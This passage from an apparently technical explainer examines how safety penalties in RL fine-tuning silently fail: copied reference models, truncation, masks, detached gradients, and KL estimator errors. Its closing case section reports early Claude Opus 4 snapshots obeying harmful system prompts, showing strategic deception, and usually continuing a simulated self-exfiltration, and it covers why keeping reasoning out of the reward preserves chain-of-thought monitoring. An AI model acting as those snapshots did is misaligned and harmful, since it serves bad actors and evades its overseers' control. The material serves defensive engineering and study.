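reference = copy.deepcopy(policy)    # the separate copy that was intended
```

In Python, the first line copies nothing. Every update to the policy also updates the reference, so the divergence stays at zero. It should be zero only at the first step, so a value still at zero after a hundred steps is a sign of trouble. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can hide this sign because two passes through the same model can give different probabilities and a small false divergence. TRL has an option to disable dropout for this reason.

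TRL also has an option, off by default, that deliberately moves the reference model. Every 512 steps, it replaces the reference weights with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. If the policy's weights move in a straight line by a distance $d$ between replacements, the gap to the reference grows toward a limit of $d/0.6$, about $1.7d$. After twenty replacements the policy is $20d$ from the original model, but the KL chart measures its distance from a reference less than $1.7d$ away. A team that turns the option on can no longer rely on the penalty to keep the policy close to a safety-trained starting model.

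Truncation removes text before any term can use it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training programs limit how many they accept:

```python
prompt = prompt[-512:]               # keep the last 512 tokens
```

Version 0.22.1 of TRL's GRPO program keeps only the last 512 tokens of a prompt by default. A 600-token prompt therefore loses its first 88 tokens, where developers usually put standing instructions such as safety rules. A reward component can still score whether the answer obeyed the rule, but the policy never received the rule and so cannot learn to follow it when it appears. When this happens, the log shows an unusually large number of prompts that are exactly 512 tokens long.

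The program also cuts completions off, by default after 256 tokens, so a grader cannot detect a violation that would have come later. An option excludes cut-off completions from the loss so that training doesn't penalise them unfairly, and Hugging Face cites research that recommends this for stability. But if the model breaks the rule mostly in long answers, the option discards the examples where the penalty was needed. A high share of cut-off completions in the log is a warning sign of this problem.

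Masks do something similar inside a single example. When developers train a model on written answers, they usually exclude the prompt from the loss:

```python
labels[is_prompt] = -100             # PyTorch skips positions marked -100
loss = cross_entropy(logits, labels)
```

If `is_prompt` also covers the answers in the safety dataset, perhaps because those conversations have a different format, the program loads and counts the examples but the model learns nothing from them. The loss averages over the remaining positions, so it looks normal. Counting the unmasked tokens in each dataset would expose the fault. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs that broke, devotes a chapter to a masking bug that silently ruins this kind of training.

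A mask can weaken a penalty in reinforcement learning too. By default, TRL applies the reward's part of the loss to every token, but an option restricts it to the tokens the policy was least certain about. The paper behind this option recommends keeping only the least certain 20%. With that restriction, a penalty in the reward doesn't directly discourage phrases that the model writes confidently, and those may include the violation.

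Labels can disconnect a reward component from its data. In an example in the older TRL documentation, a dataset contains mathematics and programming problems, each with its own reward function. Simplified, the programming function reads:

```python
if task == "coding":  reward = run_tests(completion)
else:                 reward = None    # the dataset's label is "code"
```

The function returns None for every row because "code" does not match "coding". TRL treats None as "not applicable" and ignores it, which is useful when different functions apply to different rows. Anyone who copied the example would have trained a model with a working mathematics reward and no programming reward. The overall average reward would have looked reasonable, and only the separate entry for the programming function would have lacked real values. A safety component that applied only to rows labeled "harmful"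 would disappear in the same way if the dataset used "harm".

Faults in the grader can look like progress:

```python
try:                  violation = grader(text)
except TimeoutError:  violation = 0.0    # a failed call counts as safe
```

When the grading service becomes overloaded, the logged violation rate falls. A drop within a single step suggests a grading fault, since a model rarely improves that quickly. Developers have also left entire safety datasets out of a run, or included reasoning text in a grader's input when it should have been withheld.

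### A value with no path to the parameters

Several ordinary lines of PyTorch cut a penalty out of the computation graph. The simplest convert it to a plain number or detach it:

```python
penalty = cost(outputs).mean().item()    # .detach() has the same effect
loss = task_loss + lam * penalty
```

Programmers use `.item()` all the time to send values to a log, and the mistake is to reuse the logged number in the loss. Another version starts from a reasonable wish to save memory:

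```python
with torch.no_grad():                    # record no graph in this block
    penalty = cost_model(outputs).mean()
```

The cost model, which scores harmfulness, is not being trained, so the programmer runs it under `no_grad`, which turns off graph recording. But the gradient has to pass back through the cost model to reach the policy's outputs, and `no_grad` blocks it. Freezing the cost model's parameters instead would have let the gradient through.

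A programmer can also break the path by collecting the values in a list and building a new tensor, PyTorch's name for an array of numbers:

```python
values = [cost(o).item() for o in outputs]
penalty = torch.tensor(values, requires_grad=True).mean()
```

Setting `requires_grad=True` gives the new tensor a gradient but doesn't fix the problem, because the tensor has no link to the model and the optimiser doesn't hold it. The setting also removes a useful error. PyTorch normally raises an error when a developer tries to compute gradients from a detached penalty on its own, because the penalty has no graph. In the full loss, the task term has a graph, so the error never appears. With `requires_grad=True`, it doesn't appear even when the penalty is alone.

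Penalties on a model's text have a further trap, because text consists of discrete choices:

```python
tokens = logits.argmax(-1)               # pick the likeliest token each time
loss = task_loss + lam * cost_model(tokens).mean()
```

Each token is represented by an integer index into a fixed vocabulary. A tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change which token is chosen, so the choice has no useful gradient, and PyTorch passes none through it. To train against a score on finished text, developers have to put that score in the reward instead.

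All these faults look the same in a log. The penalty has plausible values that change with the data, but it doesn't fall over the run, or it rises as the model gets better at its task. A penalty whose coefficient is too small also looks like this. Another fault occurs in some KL penalties, which stay connected to the parameters but produce the wrong gradient.

The printed loss can mislead in the other direction too. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a TRL user worried about a log full of zeros, although the gradients had a size of about 0.06 to 0.12 and the model was learning. The explanation lies in the reward part of GRPO's loss, which multiplies each token's weight by

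$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{[\pi_\theta]_{\text{no grad}}}$$

The ratio's numerator and denominator are the same probability, so the ratio is always 1, but only the numerator passes a gradient. The weights within a group sum to zero. With one update per batch and the original way of averaging over tokens, the reward part of the loss is therefore exactly zero but has a non-zero gradient. The printed loss is then β times the KL value, and this product can be small enough to appear as 0.0.

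PyTorch's compiler converts a model's code into a graph of operations that runs faster, but the graph can be wrong even when the code is correct. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 116 confirmed bugs in which the compiled model gave wrong outputs without raising an error. In 18 of them, the compiler had captured the wrong computation from the user's code. In five others, it had wrongly reused a stored graph after something in the model had changed. A bug of this last type could in principle freeze a safety term's coefficient at zero when it is supposed to rise during warm-up.

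### Averages that shrink the penalty

A penalty can reach every parameter and still be too diluted to matter:

```python
penalty = violation.sum() / 1024         # average over the whole batch
penalty = violation.sum() / 16           # average over the risky prompts
```

Suppose a batch of 1,024 examples contains 16 risky prompts, and the model breaks the rule on two of them, with a violation score of 1 each time. The average over the whole batch is about 0.002, while the average over only the risky prompts is 0.125, which is 64 times as large. A coefficient tuned for the risky-prompt average is therefore far too small for the whole-batch average. Doubling the batch size with ordinary examples also halves the whole-batch penalty. In the log, a diluted penalty stays near zero, as it would for a model that rarely breaks the rule.

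Language model training also averages the loss over tokens. The original GRPO loss averages within each completion and then across completions, while the default in TRL 0.22.1 divides by the total number of tokens. For two completions of 100 and 900 tokens, the original formula gives each token in the short one a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one 1/1,800. The newer formula gives every token 1/1,000. Switching to it makes a penalty on the long completion 1.8 times as strong and a penalty on the short one one-fifth as strong, even with β and the reward weights unchanged. The maintainers changed the formula because the old one under-penalised long, poor answers, so the new one is probably better for most users, but a coefficient from an old run may need retuning.

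GRPO also rescales rewards. After subtracting the group's average, TRL by default divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight completions each earn a task reward of 1 and one of them loses 0.01 for breaking a rule, that completion gets a weight of about −2.6. A penalty of 1 would also give about −2.6, so the size of the penalty makes almost no difference in this group.

If four of the eight completions instead earn 1 and the other four earn 0, a penalty of 0.01 on one of the successful completions lowers its weight only from 1 to about 0.985. The penalty therefore has a large effect when every answer succeeds but almost none on hard prompts where success varies, and those may be the prompts on which a model is more likely to cheat. TRL can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch or skip the division. It also logs the average and spread of each reward function separately,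 so a developer can compare the spread of a safety component with that of the task reward.

### Parameters in the wrong optimiser group

An optimiser changes only the parameters that the programmer hands to it. Anything that joins the model later stays as it was:

```python
optimizer = AdamW(model.parameters())
model.safety_head = Linear(4096, 1)      # created after the optimiser
loss = task_loss + lam * head_loss(model.safety_head(hidden))
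```

The new layer receives a gradient at every step, so a check for missing gradients would not detect the problem. Its weights never change because the optimiser's parameter list does not include them. The rest of the model may adapt to the layer's random starting weights, which can lower the logged loss.

Optimisers also let programmers sort parameters into groups with different settings. Weight decay usually applies to the large weight matrices and leaves out normalisation layers, and many programs choose the groups by name:

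```python
skip = [p for n, p in model.named_parameters() if "norm" in n]
decay = [p for n, p in model.named_parameters() if "norm" not in n]
```

In a model whose normalisation layers have names such as `ln_1`, the `skip` list is empty and the decay applies to everything. If the condition matches too many names, the decay misses weights that should shrink. The weight decay coefficient in the settings file is the same in both cases.

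Bloomberg's engineers made a mistake of this kind while training BloombergGPT, a language model for finance with 50 billion parameters. They report in their 2023 paper that the code had wrongly applied weight decay to the multipliers in the normalisation layers. These multipliers set the scale of the model's internal signals. They start at 1, and weight decay pulls them towards 0. Standard charts don't show which parameters a regulariser acts on, so a developer has to print the parameter groups or look at how the individual weights have moved.

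Weight decay can also be missing. TRL's GRPO program sets it to 0.0 by default, so a team that switches from other software and expects its usual value has to set that value explicitly.

### Rounding

The last stage is storage. Rounding in the 16-bit format bf16 erases any update smaller than 1/512 of a weight, such as an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1, however often the program repeats it:

```python
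w = torch.tensor(1.0, dtype=torch.bfloat16)
for _ in range(1000): w -= 0.001         # w is still 1.0
```

With exact arithmetic, the weight would have fallen to 0.

The learning rates typical of reinforcement learning make this a practical concern. TRL's GRPO default is 0.000001, and a typical step with Adam is no larger than the learning rate. Unless the program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, a step of that size has no effect on bf16 weights above about 0.0005. The task updates are lost along with the safety updates, so the reward stalls and the fault is fairly easy to notice.

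A penalty can also vanish on its own, before the optimiser runs. Suppose the task's gradient for some parameter is 1.0, the penalty's is 0.001, and the program adds them in bf16. The sum rounds to 1.0. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights does not help, because the gradient that reaches the optimiser no longer includes the penalty's contribution. The program has to add the gradients in 32-bit precision as well. The log would still show the correct penalty value, and a separate measurement of the penalty's gradient would also look normal, because the rounding that removes it happens only in the addition.

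Rounding in the printed total is harmless by comparison. In bf16, a loss of 2.0 plus a penalty of 0.0002 prints as 2.0, but backpropagation still includes the gradient of each term.

### How common these faults are

Studies of bug reports confirm that most of these kinds of fault occur, although none of the studies counts safety terms separately. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) classified 308 resolved bugs in three frameworks that spread the training of large models over many processors. The three most common symptoms were crashes, failed installations, and programs that ran normally but produced wrong results. Configuration errors were among the four most common causes. In one case, the code that supplies prompts kept loading the same ones while the program continued to run. If a dataset's safety prompts came later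 in the file, that code would never have loaded them.

Yu and colleagues also found that nearly every type of cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so a wrong result is little help in locating the fault. The fixes were often small, with 48% changing no more than ten lines. Like other studies that count fixed bugs, theirs probably under-represents faults that leave the main metrics intact.

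The compiler study suggests that developers take wrong results seriously once they find them. Of 296 PyTorch reports that maintainers marked high priority in the year to April 2025, 138 concerned the compiler. Li and colleagues found that in 57 of these the compiled model gave incorrect outputs, almost as many as the crashes. In their larger collection of 116 bugs, the most common type (21.6%) involved code that overwrites stored values while another variable still refers to the same memory. One compiler bug stopped a training run of the language model OLMo from converging.

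The bugs listed in TRL's release notes are closer to a lost safety term, because they occurred in the programs where developers set KL penalties and rewards. Version 0.12.0, which repaired the zero coefficients in five training programs, also corrected the KL loss in a sixth. Version 0.16.0 corrected how the GRPO program averaged its loss. Safety's copy of the notes lists these fixes as single lines among dozens of routine changes, so a user who had trained a model with an affected version would have had to read the list to learn of the bug.

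## A penalty with the right value and the wrong gradient

A KL penalty can stay connected to the parameters, log a correct value at every step and still fail to limit how far the policy drifts. The cause is a mathematical mistake, so searching the code for misspelt settings and detached values won't reveal it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers, and they suspect that it affects TRL.

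The mistake is possible because a program can't compute the divergence exactly, which would mean averaging over every completion the policy could write. There are far too many, so programs sample a few completions and apply to each one a formula whose average is the divergence. But a formula can have the right average value and the wrong average gradient, and a log contains only the value.

### Three formulas for one divergence

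Most libraries take their formulas from a blog post by John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO. For a sampled completion $y$, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The three formulas, known as estimators, are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The estimator $k_1$ is the quantity averaged in the definition of the KL divergence, so its average equals the true divergence. Its individual values vary widely and are negative for any completion to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the policy does. $k_3$ adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero over the policy's own samples, so it leaves the average unchanged, but it makes every value zero or more and usually reduces the variation. $k_2$ is never negative either, but its average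 differs somewhat from the true divergence.

Suppose a policy gives completion A a probability of 0.8 and completion B a probability of 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. Then $k_1$ is 0.470 for A and −0.916 for B, and its average is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193, the exact divergence. $k_3$ is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B. It also averages 0.193, but its standard deviation is about a third of $k_1$'s. $k_2$ averages 0.172.

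Although $k_3$ looks like the best choice on these figures, the optimiser uses only the penalty's gradient, and the usual argument for $k_3$ is about the penalty's value. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives that argument: the average is correct, the variance is lower and the value is never negative, which helps to keep training stable.

Even the value of $k_3$ can be too low when the policy has become much narrower than the reference. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* shows this with two bell curves, one for the policy and one, five times as wide, for the reference. The true divergence was 1.134. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, $k_1$ averaged between 1.126 and 1.135, but $k_3$ averaged between 0.66 and 0.98. The average of $k_3$ depends on rare samples with enormous values, so it is too low when a trial misses them. A chart of $k_3$ could therefore understate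 the drift of a policy that has collapsed onto a few answers.

### What automatic differentiation leaves out

The parameters affect the divergence in two ways. They change how often the policy writes each completion, and they change the log ratio that the formula assigns to it. The product rule gives one sum for each effect:

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;+\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

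The right-hand sum is always zero. Since $\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\pi(y)$, it equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is 1 whatever the parameters are. The same identity turns the left-hand sum into an average over samples, so the true gradient is

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[k_1\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

A program that puts an estimator in the loss doesn't compute this. By the time it calculates the loss, it has already drawn the samples, and automatic differentiation follows only the formula that it applies to them:

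```python
log_ratio = logp - ref_logp                            # one value per sample
loss = task_loss + beta * log_ratio.mean()             # k1 in the loss
loss = task_loss + beta * (0.5 * log_ratio**2).mean()  # k2 in the loss
```

With $k_1$, the gradient of each sample's value is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, because the reference model is frozen and contributes no slope. The average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla k_1\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = 0$$

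The program has calculated only the sum that equals zero. Replacing the reference model with a completely different one would change the logged penalty but not the gradient of any sample. Increasing β doesn't help, because it only multiplies that zero sum.

The gradient of $k_2$ is $k_1 \nabla\log\pi(y)$ by the chain rule, so its average is exactly the true gradient, even though its average value is slightly off. For $k_3$, the gradient of each sample is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and the average works out as

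$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla k_3\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is the gradient of a different divergence, the forward KL, which swaps the two models. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is the reverse KL.

The two-completion policy shows the difference in numbers. Let $z$ be the policy's logit, the number that a standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts into the probability of A. The slope of $\log\pi$ with respect to $z$ is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Differentiating the divergence directly gives 0.8 × 0.2 × log 4 = 0.222. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers $z$ and brings the policy back towards the reference. As losses, the three estimators give these average gradients:

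- $k_1$: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0
- $k_2$: 0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.916 × 0.8 = 0.222
- $k_3$: 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.3

Here $k_3$ gives a larger gradient than the intended penalty, but it can also give a much smaller one. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to a harmful completion that the reference model gives only 0.001. The true gradient on that completion's logit is 1.73, and $k_3$ in the loss gives 0.50. If the reference probability were one in a million, the true gradient would double to 3.45 and the one from $k_3$ would still be 0.50. The reverse KL penalizes the policy for producing text that the reference model would rarely write, which is what a team wants from a penalty that protects earlier safety training. The forward KL mainly penalizes it for giving too little probability to text that the reference model would write.

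Tang and Munos show how little the value reveals about the gradient. They multiply the extra part of $k_3$ by a number $c$:

$$-\log u + c\,(u - 1)$$

The estimator's average equals the correct divergence for any $c$, but when it is used in the loss, its average gradient is $c$ times the forward KL gradient. Setting $c$ to 1 gives $k_3$, and setting it to 0 gives $k_1$. Setting it to −1 would push the policy away from the reference, while the logged average would still be correct. Tang and Munos call the constraint from $k_3$ incidental because it comes entirely from a term included only to reduce variance.

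### The same formulas in the reward

When the estimate goes in the reward, as in PPO, the policy update multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. With $k_1$ in the reward, the penalty's average gradient is $\mathbb{E}[k_1\nabla\log\pi(y)]$, which is the true gradient. $k_1$ is therefore the correct choice in the reward, even though its gradient averages to zero when it is used in the loss.

When $k_3$ is moved to the reward, its average gradient is the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient. For the two-completion policy, that is 0.222 − 0.3 = −0.078. The sign is wrong, so the penalty raises the probability of A above 0.8 and moves the policy further from the reference.

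| Estimator | Average value (true: 0.193) | Average gradient in the loss (true: 0.222) | Average gradient in the reward (true: 0.222) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| $k_2$ | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

Each placement accounts for only one of the two effects in the product rule. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that a program can recover the true gradient by adding an estimator with the correct average value to both the reward and the loss. For $k_3$ in the table, the two gradients add up to 0.222.

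Training libraries often let users choose the estimator and the placement separately. To get $k_1$ in the reward in OpenRLHF, for example, Shah and colleagues advise choosing $k_1$ and leaving off the option that puts the penalty in the loss. A user who chose $k_1$ for its correct average and also turned on that option would have no working penalty, even though both settings look sensible.

### Two traps for testers

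Checking that the penalty's gradient isn't zero usually fails to catch $k_1$ in the loss, because that gradient is zero only on average. In the two-completion example, a single sample gives 0.2 or −0.8, and a batch of 100 gives exactly zero only if A comes up exactly 80 times, which has a probability of about 10%. The useless penalty therefore passes the test about 90% of the time because of sampling noise. Averaging over more samples exposes the problem, because the noise typically falls from about 0.04 with 100 samples to 0.004 with 10,000, while a correct gradient stays near 0.222.

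The definition of an active term requires comparing an update with the penalty to one without it, and this comparison can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the batch is a single sample of B and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on $k_1$ alone raises $z$ by 0.08 and the probability of A to about 0.812. The actual divergence rises from 0.193 to 0.211, but the penalty seems to have worked because $k_1$, recalculated on the same sample, falls from −0.916 to −0.981. The tester has to measure the exact divergence, which is easy with a tiny vocabulary, and average the result over many batches.

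The other mistake is to run the test on a freshly loaded model, where the policy still matches the reference. At that point, the correct penalty, with $k_2$ in the loss, has a gradient of exactly zero on every sample, but $k_1$ still produces noise. If both models give A and B equal probability, for example, each sample's $k_1$ gradient is 0.5 or −0.5. A test for a non-zero gradient would therefore reject $k_2$ and accept $k_1$, even though $k_1$ is useless as a penalty.

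To tell $k_2$ from $k_3$, a test needs a policy and a reference that clearly disagree, such as ones that give A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. When the policy is only slightly away from the reference and gives A a probability of 0.51, both penalties have an average gradient of about 0.010 in the loss.

### Results from training runs

Tang and Munos ran small simulations with 100 possible outputs and four samples per update, starting with a policy far from the reference and training only on the penalty. The divergence rose with $k_1$ in the loss, probably because the noise made the parameters drift randomly. It fell with $k_3$ in the loss, but more slowly than with the correct gradient.

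*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* tested the estimators on two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5-Math, trained with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems for 200 steps. β was 0.5, and every update used fresh samples. The table gives the average benchmark scores after training.

| Penalty in the loss | Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | General reasoning, 7 billion parameters |
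|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| $k_1$ | 30.9 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| $k_2$ | 24.0 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| $k_3$ | 24.1 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

The training curves with $k_1$ were almost the same as those with no penalty. Late in training, the larger model drifted further from the reference with $k_1$ than with no penalty. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ kept the policy closer to the reference, and $k_2$ kept it closest.

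A team that compared only these scores would choose the broken penalty, which beats the correct one by 12 points in mathematics on the larger model. Much of that gap is due to the high β, which was at least five times the top of the range Lambert describes as common. An ordinary run would probably show a smaller difference, which would be even harder for the team to notice.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They put $k_1$ and $k_3$ in each of the two places:

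- With $k_1$ in the loss, training became unstable in two of the four Qwen runs and three of the four Llama runs.
- With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely in both models at every value of β.
- With $k_3$ in the loss or $k_1$ in the reward, training was stable.

The instability with $k_1$ in the loss is plausible because the noise grows in proportion to β. A team that raised β to stop its policy from drifting would add noise without constraining the policy any further. The collapses with $k_3$ in the reward fit the reversed sign in the two-completion example.

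Of the two stable arrangements, $k_1$ in the reward led to better models. At a β of 0.05, the Qwen model scored a relative 6.21% higher on mathematics than with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19.06% higher on college science questions, a subject outside its training. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than in science (3.65%). Shah and colleagues examined the forward KL and the randomness of the policies' outputs, and found that neither explained the difference.

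The choice between $k_3$ and the correct gradient seems to matter more the further the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001, both gave similar rewards for the same amount of drift. They then trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy began far from its reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ in the loss made little progress. They suspect that long reinforcement learning runs would also show a difference, because they let the policy move far.

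Large gaps cause a further problem for $k_3$, because $u$ grows exponentially with the difference in log probability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applied the estimators to whole answers at once, compared all three on Sudoku puzzles, and chose $k_2$ to avoid this exponential growth.

The evidence that $k_1$ in the loss is inactive is strong, because the derivation, the simulations and the language model runs agree. The evidence also establishes that $k_3$ in the loss imposes a different constraint from the intended one. None of the experiments measured whether a model kept its safety training, so they don't show how much of it a model would lose because of that difference.

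### Later tokens and older samples

The derivations so far treat a whole completion as one choice. In practice, programs compute an estimator for each token and sum them. When the penalty is in the loss, the gradient of this sum omits the effect of an early token on the divergence at later tokens.

For example, suppose the policy and the reference both begin a reply with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" half the time. After "Sure", the policy's text has drifted from the reference's, which adds an average divergence of 1. After "Sorry", it adds none. Making "Sorry" more likely would reduce the total divergence, and the true gradient on the logit for "Sure" is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. A token-by-token $k_2$ loss gives a gradient of zero for the opening word, because the two models agree on it. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, including the effect on later tokens reduced the divergence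 faster.

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) restore this effect by taking each token's weight and subtracting β times the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end. They tested the method on three Qwen3 models and counted the problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the largest model solved 63.9% with the new method, 51.3% with the usual penalty in the loss and 53.1% with no penalty. But a 4-billion-parameter model solved only 41.1% with the new method, compared with 46.5% with the usual penalty.

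Their results also complicate the advice to put $k_1$ in the reward. When Yao and colleagues put the KL penalty in the reward under GRPO, all three models collapsed. This is probably because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make even a tiny penalty large when every completion earns the same task reward. Shah and colleagues' main experiments used an algorithm that subtracts an average from the reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A correct estimator in the correct place can therefore still fail if later code rescales the reward.

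Samples from an older policy cause a separate error. To save time, many programs make several updates with the same batch, or generate text on other machines with slightly outdated weights. The derivations assume that the completions come from the current policy. The standard correction is to multiply each sample by an importance ratio, $\rho = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the text. According to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, programs with the penalty in the loss usually omit this ratio. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO corrects it automatically, because PPO multiplies the whole reward term by the ratio.

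*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, multiplies $k_3$ by the importance ratio and lets the gradient pass through both. The product rule then gives

$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3) = \rho\,(k_3 + 1 - u)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \rho\,k_1\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Averaged over the older samples, the corrected gradient is the true reverse KL gradient for the choice of a single token, so the correction fixes the direction of the penalty as well as accounting for the outdated samples. Yao and colleagues point out that it doesn't restore the effect on later tokens. The DeepSeek report notes that the uncorrected version is particularly bad when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. If the policy's probability is 0.001 and the reference's is 0.5, the uncorrected formula multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ by −499, and the corrected one multiplies it by about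 −6.2 times the importance ratio.

The correction is useful even with fresh samples, where the importance ratio is always 1. The code must still compute the ratio with a numerator that passes a gradient, as in the reward part of GRPO's loss. Replacing the ratio with the number 1 to simplify the code would not change any logged value, but the gradient in the two-completion example would go from 0.222 back to 0.3.

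### The case for k3 or no penalty

Some of the experiments support training reasoning models without a KL penalty, which is common practice and TRL's default. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, it did best without a penalty. Both models in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* also scored far better in mathematics without a penalty than with a working one.

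Other tasks need the penalty for stability. Shah and colleagues found that training on number puzzles with heavily outdated samples was unstable without a penalty and stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, at a β of only 0.005. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO collapsed without the KL penalty when a small model had to reverse sequences of seven symbols, with the error rate rising from 14.5% to 66.6%.

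Using $k_3$ in the loss is also reasonable. It trained stably in all of Shah and colleagues' experiments, and it does pull the policy towards the reference. Tang and Munos call it a bug but acknowledge that a concurrent group treats the forward KL as a design choice. Whether the penalty counts as active depends on which divergence the team meant to reduce, so the team should write that down before choosing a formula. If they meant to reduce the reverse KL, $k_2$ in the loss gives the right gradient for each token, and $k_1$ in the reward also accounts for later tokens, provided the code doesn't rescale the reward.

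Training with β deliberately set to zero can produce nearly the same curves as training with $k_1$ in the loss. But a team that sets β to zero knows its policy is unconstrained, and can use other means to protect the model's safety training.

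## Documented cases at AI developers and in published research

Bug fixes in open training libraries are public, but AI companies keep most of their training code private, so outsiders usually learn that a safety term failed only if the company reports it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported a missing safety dataset and two failures of a rule for keeping the chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI has reported a failure of the same rule. Academic code is easier to inspect, and researchers who reran one published experiment found that its reward couldn't depend on whether an answer was correct. The oldest case here is a reward that had the wrong sign for one night in 2019.

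### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

Companies that build products on a language model can give it a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's messages. Some system prompts are harmful, such as one that tells the model to help customers buy illegal goods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, reports that the company mistakenly left a dataset out of finetuning, the later training on selected examples. It was the only finetuning dataset that included harmful system prompts.

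Early snapshots of the model followed such prompts even in extreme cases. In simulated environments, a snapshot playing a shopping assistant for illegal markets ordered fentanyl and stolen identity information, and searched at length for weapons-grade nuclear material. Other snapshots gave advice on building explosives and attacking infrastructure. Early snapshots also almost always complied with a system prompt to sell sham medical products through an advice app.

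Without such a system prompt, the model normally showed a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, so a test that sent only the requests could have given reassuring results.

Anthropic noticed the behaviour during its first broad alignment assessment, which looked for deception, hidden goals and similar problems. Compliance with harmful system prompts was not the main focus, but it accounted for many of the most worrying results. While investigating these results, staff discovered that the dataset was missing and restored it before training ended. Many of the snapshots were too compliant, so the dataset was probably missing for a substantial part of finetuning, but the company gives no dates. The final model very rarely complies, usually when the tester has also written part of its replies.

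It is uncertain how much of the problem came from the missing dataset. Anthropic does not think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the behaviour took several kinds of changes to the finetuning. To measure the dataset's contribution, the company would have needed to compare two runs that differed only in whether they included it.

The fault also affected an outside evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early snapshot and found more strategic deception than in any leading model it had studied. It advised Anthropic not to use the snapshot, even internally. Anthropic attributes these results largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's excessive obedience to system prompts, because Apollo told the model in most tests to pursue a goal no matter what. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model. It concluded from similar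 scenarios of its own that the final model behaved about as well as others already in use.

Developers may be unable to fix such a problem fully if they find it late. When told in a system prompt that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, Claude Opus 4 usually continued the escape. Ordinary training had barely penalised this, and Anthropic added targeted training only near the end, so the behaviour largely remained in the released model.

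### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

Developers read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it, for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning normally makes this text informative because the model isn't penalised for what it writes there and training favours reasoning that helps it reach a high-scoring answer. If the reward depends on the reasoning, however, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

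Anthropic had a practice of not training on the chain of thought, which Anthropic (2025) confirmed in a December addition to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. This safety term has no coefficient and no value to plot, and one careless line can break it:

```python
score = grader(prompt, reasoning + answer)   # should receive only the answer
```

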